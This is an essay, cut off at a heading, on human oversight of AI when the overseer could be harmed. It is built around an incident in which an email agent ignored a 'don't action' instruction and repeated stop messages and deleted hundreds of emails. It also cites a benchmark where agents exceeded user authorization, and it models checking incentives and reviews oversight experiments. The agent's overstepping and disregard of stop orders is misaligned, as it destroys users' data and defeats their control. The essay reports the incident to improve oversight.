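# When the human overseer of an AI system is also the person it could hurt

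## What it means for an overseer to be at risk

Human oversight means giving an automated system an overseer, a person whose task is to notice, judge and stop actions that could do harm. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Overseers differ in how much they themselves could lose. The driver of a partly automated car may die if the automation fails and she does not react, whereas a recruiter who supervises a program for ranking job applicants is not harmed when it rejects the wrong person. Research on people who supervise machines gives some reasons to expect more care from the driver and some reasons to doubt it.

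Summer Yue directs work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as files, browsers and accounts). The agent ran on a Mac mini, and she gave it orders from her phone. It had handled a small test inbox for some weeks without trouble. She then pointed it at her personal inbox and asked what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent began deleting emails anyway.

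Willison (2026), a programmer and longtime blogger, reproduced Yue's posts and described her screenshot of the exchange. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands. One had the comment "nuclear option" and covered everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. Yue ran to the computer and killed the processes by hand. By then the agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

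Yue attributed what happened to compaction. A language model can take in only so much text at once, so when a long session fills that space, the agent software compresses the earlier material. She said her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the instruction to wait was lost. She had in effect asked for approval prompts, which are requests that a person permit one action of an AI agent before it runs, but her instruction was only a sentence in the chat and nothing enforced it. An actual approval prompt can be more reliable, because software outside the model can enforce it even when the model has lost the instruction.

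Her agent was not unusual in overstepping. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark with tasks drawn from documented cases, agents running on four models went beyond what the user had authorized in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The test environment was designed to leave the forbidden route open, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. The agents overstepped about as often when doing so had direct harmful consequences (17.9%) as when it had none (20.8%), so the person in charge has to supply most of the extra caution that higher stakes require.

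### Notice, judge, stop, report

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) models oversight as a loop in which a person monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides whether to act, and intervenes. An overseer who cannot deal with a problem alone can also flag it to others, such as the developers. Comparing overseers is easier if we merge assessing with deciding and count flagging as a separate step, which gives four steps: notice, judge, stop and report. Oversight quality is then how often the overseer notices a harmful action, judges it correctly, stops it in time and reports it.

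Yue noticed the deletions while they were under way, partly because the agent's commands appeared in the chat on her phone, and she judged them correctly within about a minute. Her mistake came earlier, when she decided that the arrangement was ready for her real inbox. In a reply on X, she called this a "rookie mistake" and attributed it to overconfidence after weeks of success with the test inbox. She had taken some care, though, by going through the agent's configuration files before the incident and removing every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find.

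Her oversight broke down at the third step. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) call controls that only seem to influence a system, such as a stop button that does not work, "pseudo-options". Yue's chat window came close to being one. According to OpenClaw's current help page, *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, an ordinary message sent during a run only steers it. To abort the run, the user has to send a phrase from a fixed list, with nothing else in the message. All three of Yue's orders are on that list today, but at least two were missing in February. The release notes of OpenClaw (2026) for version 2026.2.24, which came out within days of her post, list "stop openclaw" and the exact words "do not do that" as additions.

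Commenters told Yue that a plain "stop" command was already hard-coded into the agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. If they were right, she had a working stop command on her phone and did not know it, so she lacked knowledge as much as control. It is hard to blame her, because someone who types "STOP OPENCLAW" in capitals has good reason to think she has used the stop command.

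The reporting went far better. Her post drew close to ten million views. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, describes how Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, raised the case on the main stage of a large technology congress in Barcelona. Two public catalogues of AI failures also recorded the case, the OECD's in *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) and the AI Incident Database (2026) in an entry created in June. The new stop phrases match Yue's messages so closely that the developers were probably responding to her, though they gave no reason for the change. If so, her report protected other users, although some people publicly mocked her as a safety director who had lost control of her own agent.

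Yue had a strong motive to protect the inbox and knew far more than most users about how AI systems go wrong, but she still had no effective way to stop the AI when she needed one. Her case shows that harm can continue even when an overseer cares a great deal and gets two of the four steps right within a minute, though a single incident cannot show how much motive matters in general.

### Exposure and its kinds

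The AI Incident Database entry lists Yue both as a deployer of the system and as one of the people it harmed. Exposure measures this overlap as the share of the harm from a system's failure that falls on the overseer, whether to her body, property, job, licence or legal standing. It is more a way of thinking about risk than a number anyone could compute, because a lost licence and a broken leg can't be measured in a common unit. An overseer is exposed if she personally bears a substantial part of the harm.

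An overseer's share of the total harm is different from the size of her own loss. Yue's exposure was close to 1, but her loss was modest; as Ahmed remarked, the inbox may have been of supreme importance only to her. An airline pilot with two hundred passengers bears a tiny share of the deaths in a crash but still loses her life. The pilot is also exposed in any ordinary sense, so the size of the personal loss has to be considered along with the share.

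Bodily exposure is the risk of injury or death. Exposure of property and data is the risk to money, equipment, files and accounts, including Yue's emails. Professional exposure is the risk to a job, a licence or a reputation, as when a radiologist signs an AI-drafted report that misses a haemorrhage. Legal exposure is the risk of damages, fines or prosecution. One failure can create several of these risks at once. The missed haemorrhage, for example, may lead to both a lawsuit and a disciplinary hearing.

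These harms reach the overseer in different ways, and that difference probably matters more than what the harms are called. A wrong dose or a deleted file hurts its victim whether or not anyone else finds out. An overseer suffers professional or legal harm only if somebody discovers the failure and traces it to her. If her body or data is at stake, she can protect herself only by preventing the failure or limiting its damage, but if her licence is at stake, she can also keep quiet or follow procedure so closely that she isn't blamed. An overseer at bodily risk therefore has little reason to hide a near miss, while one at professional risk may have a strong reason to.

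Stepping in can also harm the overseer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes among its principles for designing oversight that overriding the system should not hurt an overseer's career under a throughput metric. Where an employer counts cases per hour, an overseer who keeps halting the system puts her job at risk. This risk is not exposure as defined above, because it comes from intervening rather than from the system's failure, but it counteracts any care that exposure produces.

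Third-party harm is harm that falls on people other than the overseer. There are three basic arrangements, in which harm can fall on the overseer alone, on third parties alone, or on both.

In one of them, the overseer bears the harm. An adult with diabetes who wears an automated insulin pump and monitors its doses is close to the pure case, because a wrong dose goes into her own body.

In another arrangement, the harm falls on someone other than the overseer. For example, an applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring system loses a job, while the overseer may be unaffected. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that responsibility would be spread so thinly between two designated overseers that neither would properly take it on.

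The harm can also fall on both the overseer and other people. For example, a crash in a partly automated car can injure the driver, her passengers and people on the road. The driver's interest in safety then only partly overlaps with theirs, since a crash that barely dents her car may kill a cyclist.

In each of these arrangements, the overseer's control over the system can vary independently of their exposure to harm. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight structures that give people the responsibility to prevent harm without the agency to do so, and an overseer in that position may be of little use even when heavily exposed.

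### Two expectations about exposed overseers

One might expect people to oversee an AI system best when it could hurt them. Checking takes effort, and overseers have more reason to make that effort when the loss would be their own. Economists use the term moral hazard for taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss. Overseers who are at risk may also know better what needs protecting. Yue could tell at a glance which of her emails mattered, which a hired monitor could not have done.

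Sterz and colleagues' account of effective oversight gives some reason to expect that an overseer at risk will check more often, notice trouble sooner and react faster than one who has the same tools but is not at risk. They argue that an overseer is effective only if she has the power to change what the system does, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own attention and actions, and intentions that fit the role. Personal risk could plausibly give her those intentions. They also hold that motivation helps a person stay informed and attentive.

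The opposing expectation starts from the other conditions on that list, because wanting to prevent a failure does not give an overseer the attention, knowledge or time to do so. Sterz and colleagues do not count motivation among the factors that contribute to an overseer's power over the system. In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) concluded from laboratory studies of watchkeeping that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. This reflects the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection of rare signals as a watch goes on.

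Bainbridge also noted that designers install an automatic system because it does the job better than a person, but then ask a person to check that it is doing the job properly. If the system weighs more factors than the overseer can, and does so faster, she cannot verify its decisions as it makes them, however much she has at stake.

Other effects work through experience and trust. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its real error rate and the stakes warrant, usually after it has worked well. Yue's account of her weeks with the test inbox fits that description, although it is one person's explanation after the event. Unlike the vigilance decrement, complacency can build up over months and affect someone who is wide awake. Automation bias is following a system's recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. To address this, Article 14 of the AI Act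 requires that overseers remain aware of a possible tendency to over-rely on a system's output.

Habituation is feeling less endangered after repeated exposure without harm. It is a particular problem for the idea that fear keeps people careful, because the fear can wear off while the danger stays the same. Risk compensation is behaving less carefully because a safeguard makes an activity feel safer. For example, a user who believes that her agent will always ask before deleting anything may give it access to an inbox that she would otherwise have withheld.

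Exposure to risk might even make an overseer's judgment worse. Sterz and colleagues suggest that feeling accountable could make overseers more attentive, but also more stressed. They add that an overseer who has to file a report after every override, and expects to have no good explanation to give, may let a doubtful output stand. Overriding then puts her at personal risk, and doing nothing is safest for her.

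The two expectations rest mainly on different explanations of why overseers fail. If overseers fail because they do not care enough, making them bear more of the loss should improve their oversight, starting with how often they check. If they fail because they cannot see the problem, understand it or act in time, this change leaves failures about as frequent and adds the overseers to the people harmed. The reason could well differ from one step of oversight to the next, so an overseer with much to lose might check more often but be no better at stopping the problems she sees.

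## How bearing the loss changes the incentive to check

Exposure to the loss can improve oversight most directly by making a check worth the overseer's time. A small model can show how strong this effect should be and where it stops. Suppose an AI agent proposes one action at a time, and the overseer can study each action for as long as she likes before she lets it run. Her time costs w dollars per second. Each action is harmful with probability p. If a harmful action goes ahead, it causes a loss of H dollars, and she bears a share s of that loss.

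Longer checks catch more, but each extra second helps less than the one before. The model therefore assumes that a check of e seconds misses a harmful action with probability exp(−e/T), where T is larger for actions that are harder to check. If T is 10 seconds, she misses 37% of harmful actions after ten seconds, 14% after twenty and 5% after thirty. Her expected cost per action is the cost of her time plus her share of the losses she fails to prevent:

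cost = we + psH × exp(−e/T)

One more second costs her w and saves her (psH/T) × exp(−e/T). She does best to stop when the two are equal, which happens at

e = T × ln(psH/(wT))

When psH is no larger than wT, she loses more than she saves by spending even one second checking, so she does best not to check.

Suppose T is 10 seconds, her time is worth $0.02 a second ($72 an hour), and a harmful action destroys $10,000 worth of data. The table shows her best choice in four cases. The last column shows the expected loss to everyone after her check.

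| Chance that an action is harmful | Loss to the overseer | Loss to others | Time she spends | Harmful actions she misses | Expected loss per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | none | 39 s | 2% | $0.20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 | 16 s | 20% | $2.00 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10,000 | none | 0 s | 100% | $0.10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | 0 s | 100% | $1.10 |

The first two rows differ only in exposure. An overseer who bears the whole loss checks for 39 seconds and misses 2% of harmful actions, while one who bears a tenth of it checks for 16 seconds and misses 20%. Checking time varies with the logarithm of her share, so each halving of that share shortens the check by only about seven seconds but doubles the proportion of harmful actions she misses.

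### Safer agents and shorter checks

In the third row the overseer again bears the whole loss, and the agent is 100 times safer than in the first. The expected loss falls only from $0.20 to $0.10 per action, because she has stopped checking. Over most of that range, as the agent goes from one harmful action in 1,000 to one in 50,000, she shortens her checks just enough that one action in 50,000 still does harm. The improvement up to that point saves her time but doesn't reduce the expected loss.

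The overseer's total cost, including her time, drops from $0.98 to $0.10 per action when she stops checking. A check isn't worth its cost here, so skipping it is neither careless nor a case of automation complacency.

That changes in the fourth row, where the same action also does $100,000 of harm to third parties. If the overseer counted that harm as her own, she would spend 17 seconds checking, at a cost of $0.34, and reduce the expected loss from $1.10 to $0.20. But the expected loss on her own $10,000 stake is still ten cents, so she still spends no time checking.

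The economist Bengt Holmström described this problem in general form in 1982. As *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) summarizes it, people who each receive a share of a joint return choose their effort according to that share, so they do too little. If nobody can observe their effort and the shares must add up to the whole, generally no division of the return solves the problem. Two overseers who split a loss therefore cannot both have the full incentive to prevent it unless someone adds penalties beyond the loss itself.

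*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms whose owners choose both how much AI capacity to run and how intensively to verify its work. The owners do not necessarily buy too little verification, and without a common risk they buy slightly too much for the capacity they have. Moving a little money from capacity to verification would still raise welfare, which suggests that the amount of AI they run is as much of a problem as the checking.

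### The price of vigilance when errors are rare

Several recent models of human oversight have nearly the same structure. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), an AI errs with probability p, and a worker catches the error with a probability that rises with her effort. A worker who makes no effort submits whatever the AI produced. The difference is that the worker has an employer, who has to give her an incentive to make the effort.

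Motivating an overseer to check gets harder as the AI becomes more reliable. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply with the AI's reliability, a result they call the human-AI contracting paradox. In the checking model, keeping an overseer checking for 39 seconds requires her to have $10,000 at stake if the agent errs once in 1,000 actions, and $1 million if it errs once in 100,000. Few employees could pay such a penalty, so threatening them with it would achieve little.

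In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a larger stake weakens a person's incentive to defer to an AI less accurate than she is, but never removes it. She follows the AI unless her own chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than a margin. That margin is the cost of her effort divided by the sum of the reward for a correct decision and the penalty for a wrong one. If her effort costs $1 and the reward and penalty total $10, she will defer to an AI that is up to ten percentage points less accurate. If they total $100, the margin shrinks to one point.

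An employer could instead reward the checking itself. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models such a reward and finds that more workers then verify the AI's output, especially those who are moderately good at verifying but had little reason to do it. In the checking model, this is equivalent to lowering w. The reward works only if the employer can distinguish real checking from, for example, keeping a page open for 39 seconds without reading it.

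### Lenders who could sell the risk

Mortgage lending provides a test of whether bearing the loss affects how carefully people check. Lenders check borrowers by screening them, but can avoid the possible loss by selling the loan. In securitization, lenders sell loans that other firms bundle into securities for investors.

In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009) studied more than one million American home loans from 2001 to 2006. They relied on a rule of thumb about the FICO score, a standard measure of a borrower's creditworthiness. They argued that investors bought loans more readily if the borrower scored at least 620. A borrower with a score of 619 is almost the same risk as one with 621, but the lender is more likely to have to keep the first borrower's loan.

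The comparison was most informative for low-documentation loans, where borrowers give little or no proof of income and the lender has to investigate for itself. Lenders securitized more than twice as many of these loans just above the cutoff as just below it. The borrowers above the cutoff should have been slightly safer, but their default rate within two years was higher by roughly half a percentage point to one point, or 10–25% of the 5% average. Keys and colleagues (2008) concluded that lenders had screened them less. For loans with full documentation, the researchers found a similar jump in securitization at a score of 600 but no significant difference in defaults, which makes sense if extra screening reveals little once the documents are in the file.

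Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accepted that defaults jump at a credit score of 620 but disputed the cause. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy a large part of American mortgages, had told lenders to check applicants below certain scores more carefully, and widely used software spread the rule. Lenders might therefore screen differently on either side of 620 even if they stood to lose the same amount on both. Keys and colleagues' main dataset contained only securitized loans, so it could not show whether the proportion of loans sold changed at the cutoff. Bubb and Kaufman used data that also included loans the lenders had kept, and found that the number of loans and the default rate jumped at 620 but the proportion sold did not.

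Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis mixed two separate markets, one served by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and the other by private buyers. In *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules* (2011), Bubb and Kaufman answered that 18% of the loans in their main sample had moved between the two kinds of owner at some point. They also found the cutoff in loans from 2008–2009, after the private market had collapsed.

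The sizes of the effects also fit the exposure explanation poorly. In one estimate in the reply, from a single lender, the proportion of loans sold rose by 1.7 percentage points from over 90%, and defaults rose by ten points from about 12%. In the checking model, missed harm is inversely proportional to the share of the loss that the checker bears. A lender that went from keeping 10% of its loans to 8.3% would therefore miss about a fifth more bad loans, far too few to explain the rise in defaults.

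Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, still found an effect on low-documentation subprime loans, using data on both securitized and bank-held mortgages. They argued that how long a loan takes to sell matters, as well as how likely it is to sell. Because of this dispute, the 620 cutoff is weak evidence about the effect of exposure to loss.

It may be better evidence about the other half of the model. In Bubb and Kaufman's 2009 version, even a lender that keeps all its loans stops investigating borrowers above a certain score, because each investigation has a fixed cost and those borrowers look safe enough. Defaults therefore jump just above that score, even though the borrowers there are slightly safer. A fixed cost makes improvement in the agent more dangerous than in the worked example. Suppose the only check available to the overseer takes 39 seconds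 and catches 98% of harmful actions. She will use it while the agent errs more than about once in 12,500 actions, and near that point the expected loss is under two cents. If the agent becomes a little safer, she drops the check and the expected loss rises to about 80 cents.

Frame (2017), in *Agency Conflicts in Residential Mortgage Securitization*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that securitization itself may not have been the problem. But he found that securitized low-documentation loans performed better when the firm issuing the securities was affiliated with the lender or had a valuable reputation at stake. This is consistent with exposure to losses making firms more careful, although these firms may also have been more careful for other reasons.

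Experiments avoid that difficulty. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011) ran randomized experiments in which loan officers at commercial banks assessed small-business loans under three pay schemes. The first rewarded every approval, the second rewarded approvals only if the loan performed, and the third did the same but also penalized defaults. They report that the third scheme led to more screening effort and more profitable lending. This is the clearest support here for the claim that people check more when they share the loss.

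Deferred pay and limited liability, which caps what an officer can lose, are common in real contracts, and both weakened the effect. In the checking model, both reduce the loss that the overseer takes into account. How much the overseer checks depends a good deal on the share that remains. After the financial crisis, the United States required securitizers or lenders to keep a 5% interest in the mortgages they securitize. With a 5% share of the loss in the first row of the table, the overseer would check for nine seconds and miss 40% of harmful actions.

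### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua varied the AI's reliability and kept the stakes the same. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each on mathematical ability alone. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how well each person had actually done. One group worked without AI. The others received recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and he told them which. Everyone earned an hourly wage and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback, and the main results come from the other 32.

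Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds more, and those with the 85% AI about one second less. Recruiters followed the weaker AI's advice roughly 53% of the time and the better AI's 74% of the time. They therefore spent more time when the AI was less reliable, as the checking model implies, but the number of clicks, Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, did not differ significantly.

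It is much less clear whether the extra time produced better decisions. Recruiters working alone were right in 72.3% of cases, compared with about 74.4% with the better AI and 75.4% with the weaker one. The one-point gap between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a second measure, which took the recruiters' confidence into account, the group with the weaker AI did better, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

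Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that the better AI would have scored 85% without any human help, so the recruiters who used it made its decisions worse and would have done better to pay less attention. This is a more serious problem for the usual reading of this experiment. He also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in more than the percentage (one had performed "very well" and the other "well"), so nobody can tell which difference the recruiters were reacting to.

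The checking model doesn't easily explain the group with the near-perfect AI. These recruiters had almost nothing to gain from reading the applications, yet they spent as long on them as the group with the 85% AI. Perhaps people hired for an hour feel they should do some work. Dell'Acqua suggested that stronger incentives might keep people more alert, but every group had the same bonus, so his experiment didn't test this.

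### Why an organization might prefer a less reliable AI

An organization might sometimes be better off with a worse AI if a better one makes people work less. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, worked out when this could happen. In their model, an employee and an AI both look for a good project. The AI succeeds with some fixed probability, while the employee's chance depends on her effort. If the AI has the final say, her effort matters only when the AI has found nothing, so she works less as it improves. If she has the final say, her effort still falls, but usually by less, because she and the AI may prefer different projects.

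In an example from the simplest version of the model, the employee's favourite project gives the organization 80% of the best possible payoff. Without an AI, she works hard enough to find it every time, so the organization gets 80%. With an AI that has the final say and succeeds half the time, she halves her effort, and the organization gets only 70%. The AI has to succeed more than 75% of the time to be worth having, or more than 80% if the employee keeps the final say. A perfect AI would still be best. The example favours the employee by assuming that she never fails when she works alone. The result also depends on her effort responding strongly to the AI's quality and on her wanting roughly what the organization wants.

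Athey and colleagues distinguish four kinds of AI that an organization might choose. A replacement AI takes over the decision, and an augmentation AI helps a person who keeps it. Better performance is welcome in both, but an organization might deliberately limit the performance of an "unreliable" AI so that its employees keep making an effort. The "antagonistic" AI is the most relevant to exposure, since its bad recommendations are particularly bad for the employee. She works harder to avoid having to rely on it, but only if she has the final say. If the AI decides, she cannot overrule it however hard she works, so making its mistakes more painful for her does not change her effort.

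An organization that wants to prevent harm should hesitate before choosing a worse AI on these grounds. The choice makes sense only if the person's extra effort is worth more than the accuracy the organization gives up, and that condition did not hold for Dell'Acqua's recruiters. Bastani and Cachon's work points to an option that sacrifices less, an AI whose weak spots people can predict. Suppose the agent in the third row of the table still errs once in 100,000 actions, but all the risk lies in a recognizable 1% of them. Within that 1%, one action in 1,000 is harmful, so a 39-second check is worthwhile again. Averaged over all actions, the expected loss per action falls from ten cents to a fifth of a cent, and the overseer spends less than half a second on each.

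### What the model leaves out

In the model, the overseer knows p, but a real overseer has to guess it, and her guess matters as much as her exposure does. If she believes the agent is a tenth as likely to err as it really is, she checks exactly as she would if she knew p but bore only a tenth of the loss. She can easily underestimate p when errors are rare. If an agent errs on average once in 1,000 actions, she has a 37% chance of seeing no errors in the first 1,000. Summer Yue's agent worked well on a test inbox for weeks, but she could learn little from that about how often it would fail on her real one.

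Incentives can also distort an overseer's estimate of the risk. Cole and colleagues found that loan officers, many with years of experience, rated the same loans as significantly less risky when their pay was permissive than when it depended on performance. Exposing the overseer to the loss might therefore improve their judgment as well as their effort, by removing a reason to see the risk as small.

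The model also treats every second of checking as equally good. If fatigue doubles T, the same 39-second check misses 14% of harmful actions instead of 2%. A larger stake helps only if it makes her look longer or more closely. The formula also assumes that noticing a harmful action is enough to stop it. If her stop command works only half the time, each check is worth half as much to her, and half of the harm she detects happens anyway.

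The model counts losses only as sums of money, so a vivid danger matters no more than an abstract one of the same size. People don't seem to treat the two alike. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes studies of overreliance on AI in which participants engaged more when checking took less effort, as the model implies, but also when the consequences of an error became more salient. Nearly all the evidence on oversight that it draws on predates agents that work through long tasks on their own. Still, if salience itself affects checking, an overseer may check more than her expected loss justifies while she feels the danger, and less once she stops feeling it.

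## Experiments that put the overseer at risk

To test whether people check more when they feel in danger, researchers have to make participants feel endangered without hurting them. Most laboratory studies of automation don't attempt this, so a participant who follows bad advice loses nothing, and may follow it only because checking takes effort. A smaller group of experiments gives people something to lose or fear, using alarming stories, money, electric shocks, threats of extra work and, in the most elaborate case, a simulated 70-metre drop.

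### A ramp in virtual reality

Hösterey, a psychologist, developed a virtual-reality test for his dissertation in which a mistake could make the participant fall. He and a colleague used it to study how 65 people checked an automated diagnosis. In a headset, each participant played an operator on another planet who travelled by capsule to broken equipment, walked along a ramp to reset it and walked back. Participants physically walked across the laboratory floor and saw the ramp either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground.

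Before stepping out, the operator had to work out which of seven atmospheric conditions she was in. Six of them would damage the ramp unless she coated it with the matching alloy. If she chose wrongly, the ramp began to crack, with visible and audible warnings. If she didn't get back to the capsule in time, the ramp broke and she fell for a second and a half before the picture faded to white.

Two particular readings from her four instruments were enough to identify a harmful condition, but she needed all four readings to be sure that the air was harmless.

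Each participant had one of two automated aids. The partial aid, which 31 people used, detected whether something was wrong and narrowed the six harmful conditions to three, so its users still had to take readings to finish the diagnosis. The full aid, which the other 34 used, displayed the exact condition and the recipe for the alloy. Its users could have done the whole job without looking at an instrument, although the experimenters asked them always to verify the diagnosis for their own safety. The difference between the groups therefore shows how much less people check when they can do the job without checking.

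The experimenters measured checking as the percentage of the necessary readings that a participant took. Someone who took one reading when she needed two scored 50%. Each participant made 32 walks, in blocks of four that alternated between the two heights, so the experimenters could compare the same person's checking at each height.

People checked more at 70 metres. The effect was medium-sized by the usual conventions, with a partial eta squared of 0.10, meaning that height accounted for 10% of the variation in checking that remained after setting aside the other factors in the analysis. Nearly all of the effect came from people with the full aid. Those with the partial aid checked about equally at both heights. They needed the readings anyway, so their checking could not vary much.

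The gap in checking between the groups was 0.94 standard deviations (Cohen's d) near the ground and 0.69 at 70 metres. If checking roughly follows a bell curve, a random person with the partial aid would check more than a random person with the full aid about 75% of the time near the ground and 69% of the time at 70 metres. Danger reduced the gap by about a quarter, so people who had a ready-made answer still relied on it a good deal at 70 metres.

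Height also affected how checking changed over time. People with the full aid checked less as the experiment went on, but a clear drop in the later blocks appeared only near the ground. Participants' ratings of how risky the walk felt also fell, mostly at 70 metres, so for a while people there kept checking even as they felt less at risk. The 32 walks with the full aid took about 22 minutes in total, far less time than a driver or a plant operator has to get used to a real hazard.

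### An aid that never erred

The experiment measured how much people checked, but it could not measure whether they would detect an aid's errors, because neither aid made any. Someone who followed the full aid blindly would have coated the ramp correctly on all 32 walks, so the full-aid group's extra checks at 70 metres could not have caught any errors. That group was also faster and more accurate than the group with the partial aid. People with the partial aid could get the diagnosis wrong, so better checking might have helped them. The experimenters found no significant effect of height on accuracy in either group.

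Everyone also knew that the danger was simulated and that they could take off the headset. They still rated the high walk as clearly riskier, and other research has found that people react to virtual heights, bodily and emotionally, much as they do to real ones. The ratings were not extreme, which the experimenters wanted for ethical reasons. A real drop might make people check more, or it might frighten them so much that they misread the instruments.

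The exclusions matter more here than usual. Three people never took a reading on any walk, despite the instruction to verify, and the experimenters left them out as outliers. That is defensible for estimating what a typical person does, but in human oversight, people who never check are the most likely to let a failure through. Including them would also have diluted the effect of height, because they checked nothing at either height. Another participant gave up after first seeing the drop, and screening for fear of heights removed one more. The results therefore omit some of the people height affected least and some of those it probably affected most.

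### What people say about trust

Participants rated their trust in the aid about the same at both heights, but they behaved differently. A researcher who had collected only the ratings would have concluded that danger made no difference.

In a later study, Hösterey tested whether trust explains why people behave differently with more and less reliable systems. He used mediation analysis, which estimates statistically how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. Of the trust measures he tried, only a single-question rating accounted for any of reliability's effect on behaviour, and only when participants were at risk. He concluded that trust ratings predict behaviour only if something is at stake, and that even then they are a limited substitute for observing behaviour directly.

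Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, had already found a similar pattern with a much milder threat. They gave 88 people a simulated flight task and a warning system that was 90% or 60% reliable. For some participants, the system's errors were mostly false alarms; for others, they were mostly missed problems. The high-risk group believed doing badly would prolong the session without extra pay. Certain aspects of trust helped explain how the system's errors affected people's responses, but only in that group.

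These findings are a reason to be cautious about surveys of overseers who are not at risk themselves. The trust these overseers report may be a poor predictor of how they will act, and an even poorer one of how they would act if the system could hurt them.

### Stories, nuisances and a swerving car

The easiest way to add danger to an experiment is with a cover story. In one route-planning task, participants relied less on an automated planner when the story included hazards on the road. In another study, *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, Lyons and Stokes (2011) asked 40 people to choose a route for a military convoy, using guidance from a human adviser and information from an automated map. As the danger of attack in the story rose, participants followed the adviser less, which suggests they relied more on the map. But the adviser gave no reasons, and in the most dangerous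 scenario his route always contradicted the record of past attacks, so participants may simply have had good grounds to ignore him.

Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn (2016), in *In Automation We Trust?*, used the same convoy task with 126 students and reported a seemingly opposite result. Students who perceived more risk trusted the human more, while their trust in the map was unrelated to risk. However, Pearson and colleagues did not vary the danger. They asked about it after the students had chosen a route, so a student impressed by the human adviser might have rated both the adviser and the danger more highly. They also measured trust, whereas Lyons and Stokes had measured reliance, and the two can differ, as they did on the ramp. Neither experiment measured whether participants checked the advice, and an overseer who becomes nervous about one source may switch to another without verifying either.

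Threats of extra work have had weaker effects than one might expect. In a flight-simulation experiment at Old Dominion University in Virginia, 40 participants steered while monitoring engine gauges with the help of a warning system that was right 70% of the time. The experimenters told half of them they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly. The threatened group felt more at risk, rating its risk at 44 on a scale from 5 to 60, compared with 30 for the others. But the experimenters found no clear effect on speed, errors or where participants looked.

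Most of these comparisons had too little data to favour either conclusion, so they aren't good evidence that the threat did nothing. The height experiment compared each participant with herself, which makes a modest effect easier to detect. The dangers also differ. Falling follows directly from a wrong diagnosis, whereas a repeat session is a later nuisance that depends on overall performance, so it gives a participant little reason to look harder at any particular alarm.

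In *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, Satterfield found that people trusted a system less after it had failed during training, but her evidence on whether trust falls as risk rises was mixed. Stuck and Tomlinson reviewed the limited research available and reported that the presence of risk and people's perception of it both affect how they behave towards automation.

*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) reports much larger differences in a driving experiment. The 40 participants used a simulator with conditional driving automation, in which the car drives itself but the driver has to take over when necessary. Drivers could watch YouTube on a tablet. They first drove for about 15 minutes in sunshine with a highly reliable system. In the next drive, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and half of the driver's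 promised pay supposedly depended on how well the drive went.

| Average per driver | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Times the driver took over | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Share of viewing time spent on the tablet | 42% | 27% |

Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers respond appropriately to risk. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot show whether drivers responded to the size of the possible loss or to its likelihood. In the checking model, the rain and the threatened pay cut raised the loss from a failure, while the swerves were evidence that failure had become more likely. A driver with nothing at stake might also look up more often after the car swerves. Everyone drove the safe route first. The researchers argue that this order should have worked against their result, since trust tends to grow with use, and they are probably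 right.

Some drivers later experienced a more serious failure, in which the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. They watched the road more when the failure began, but soon went back to the tablet. By the end of the drive, less than 15 minutes after the swerves, they were monitoring the road no more than at the beginning.

### Fear without an incentive

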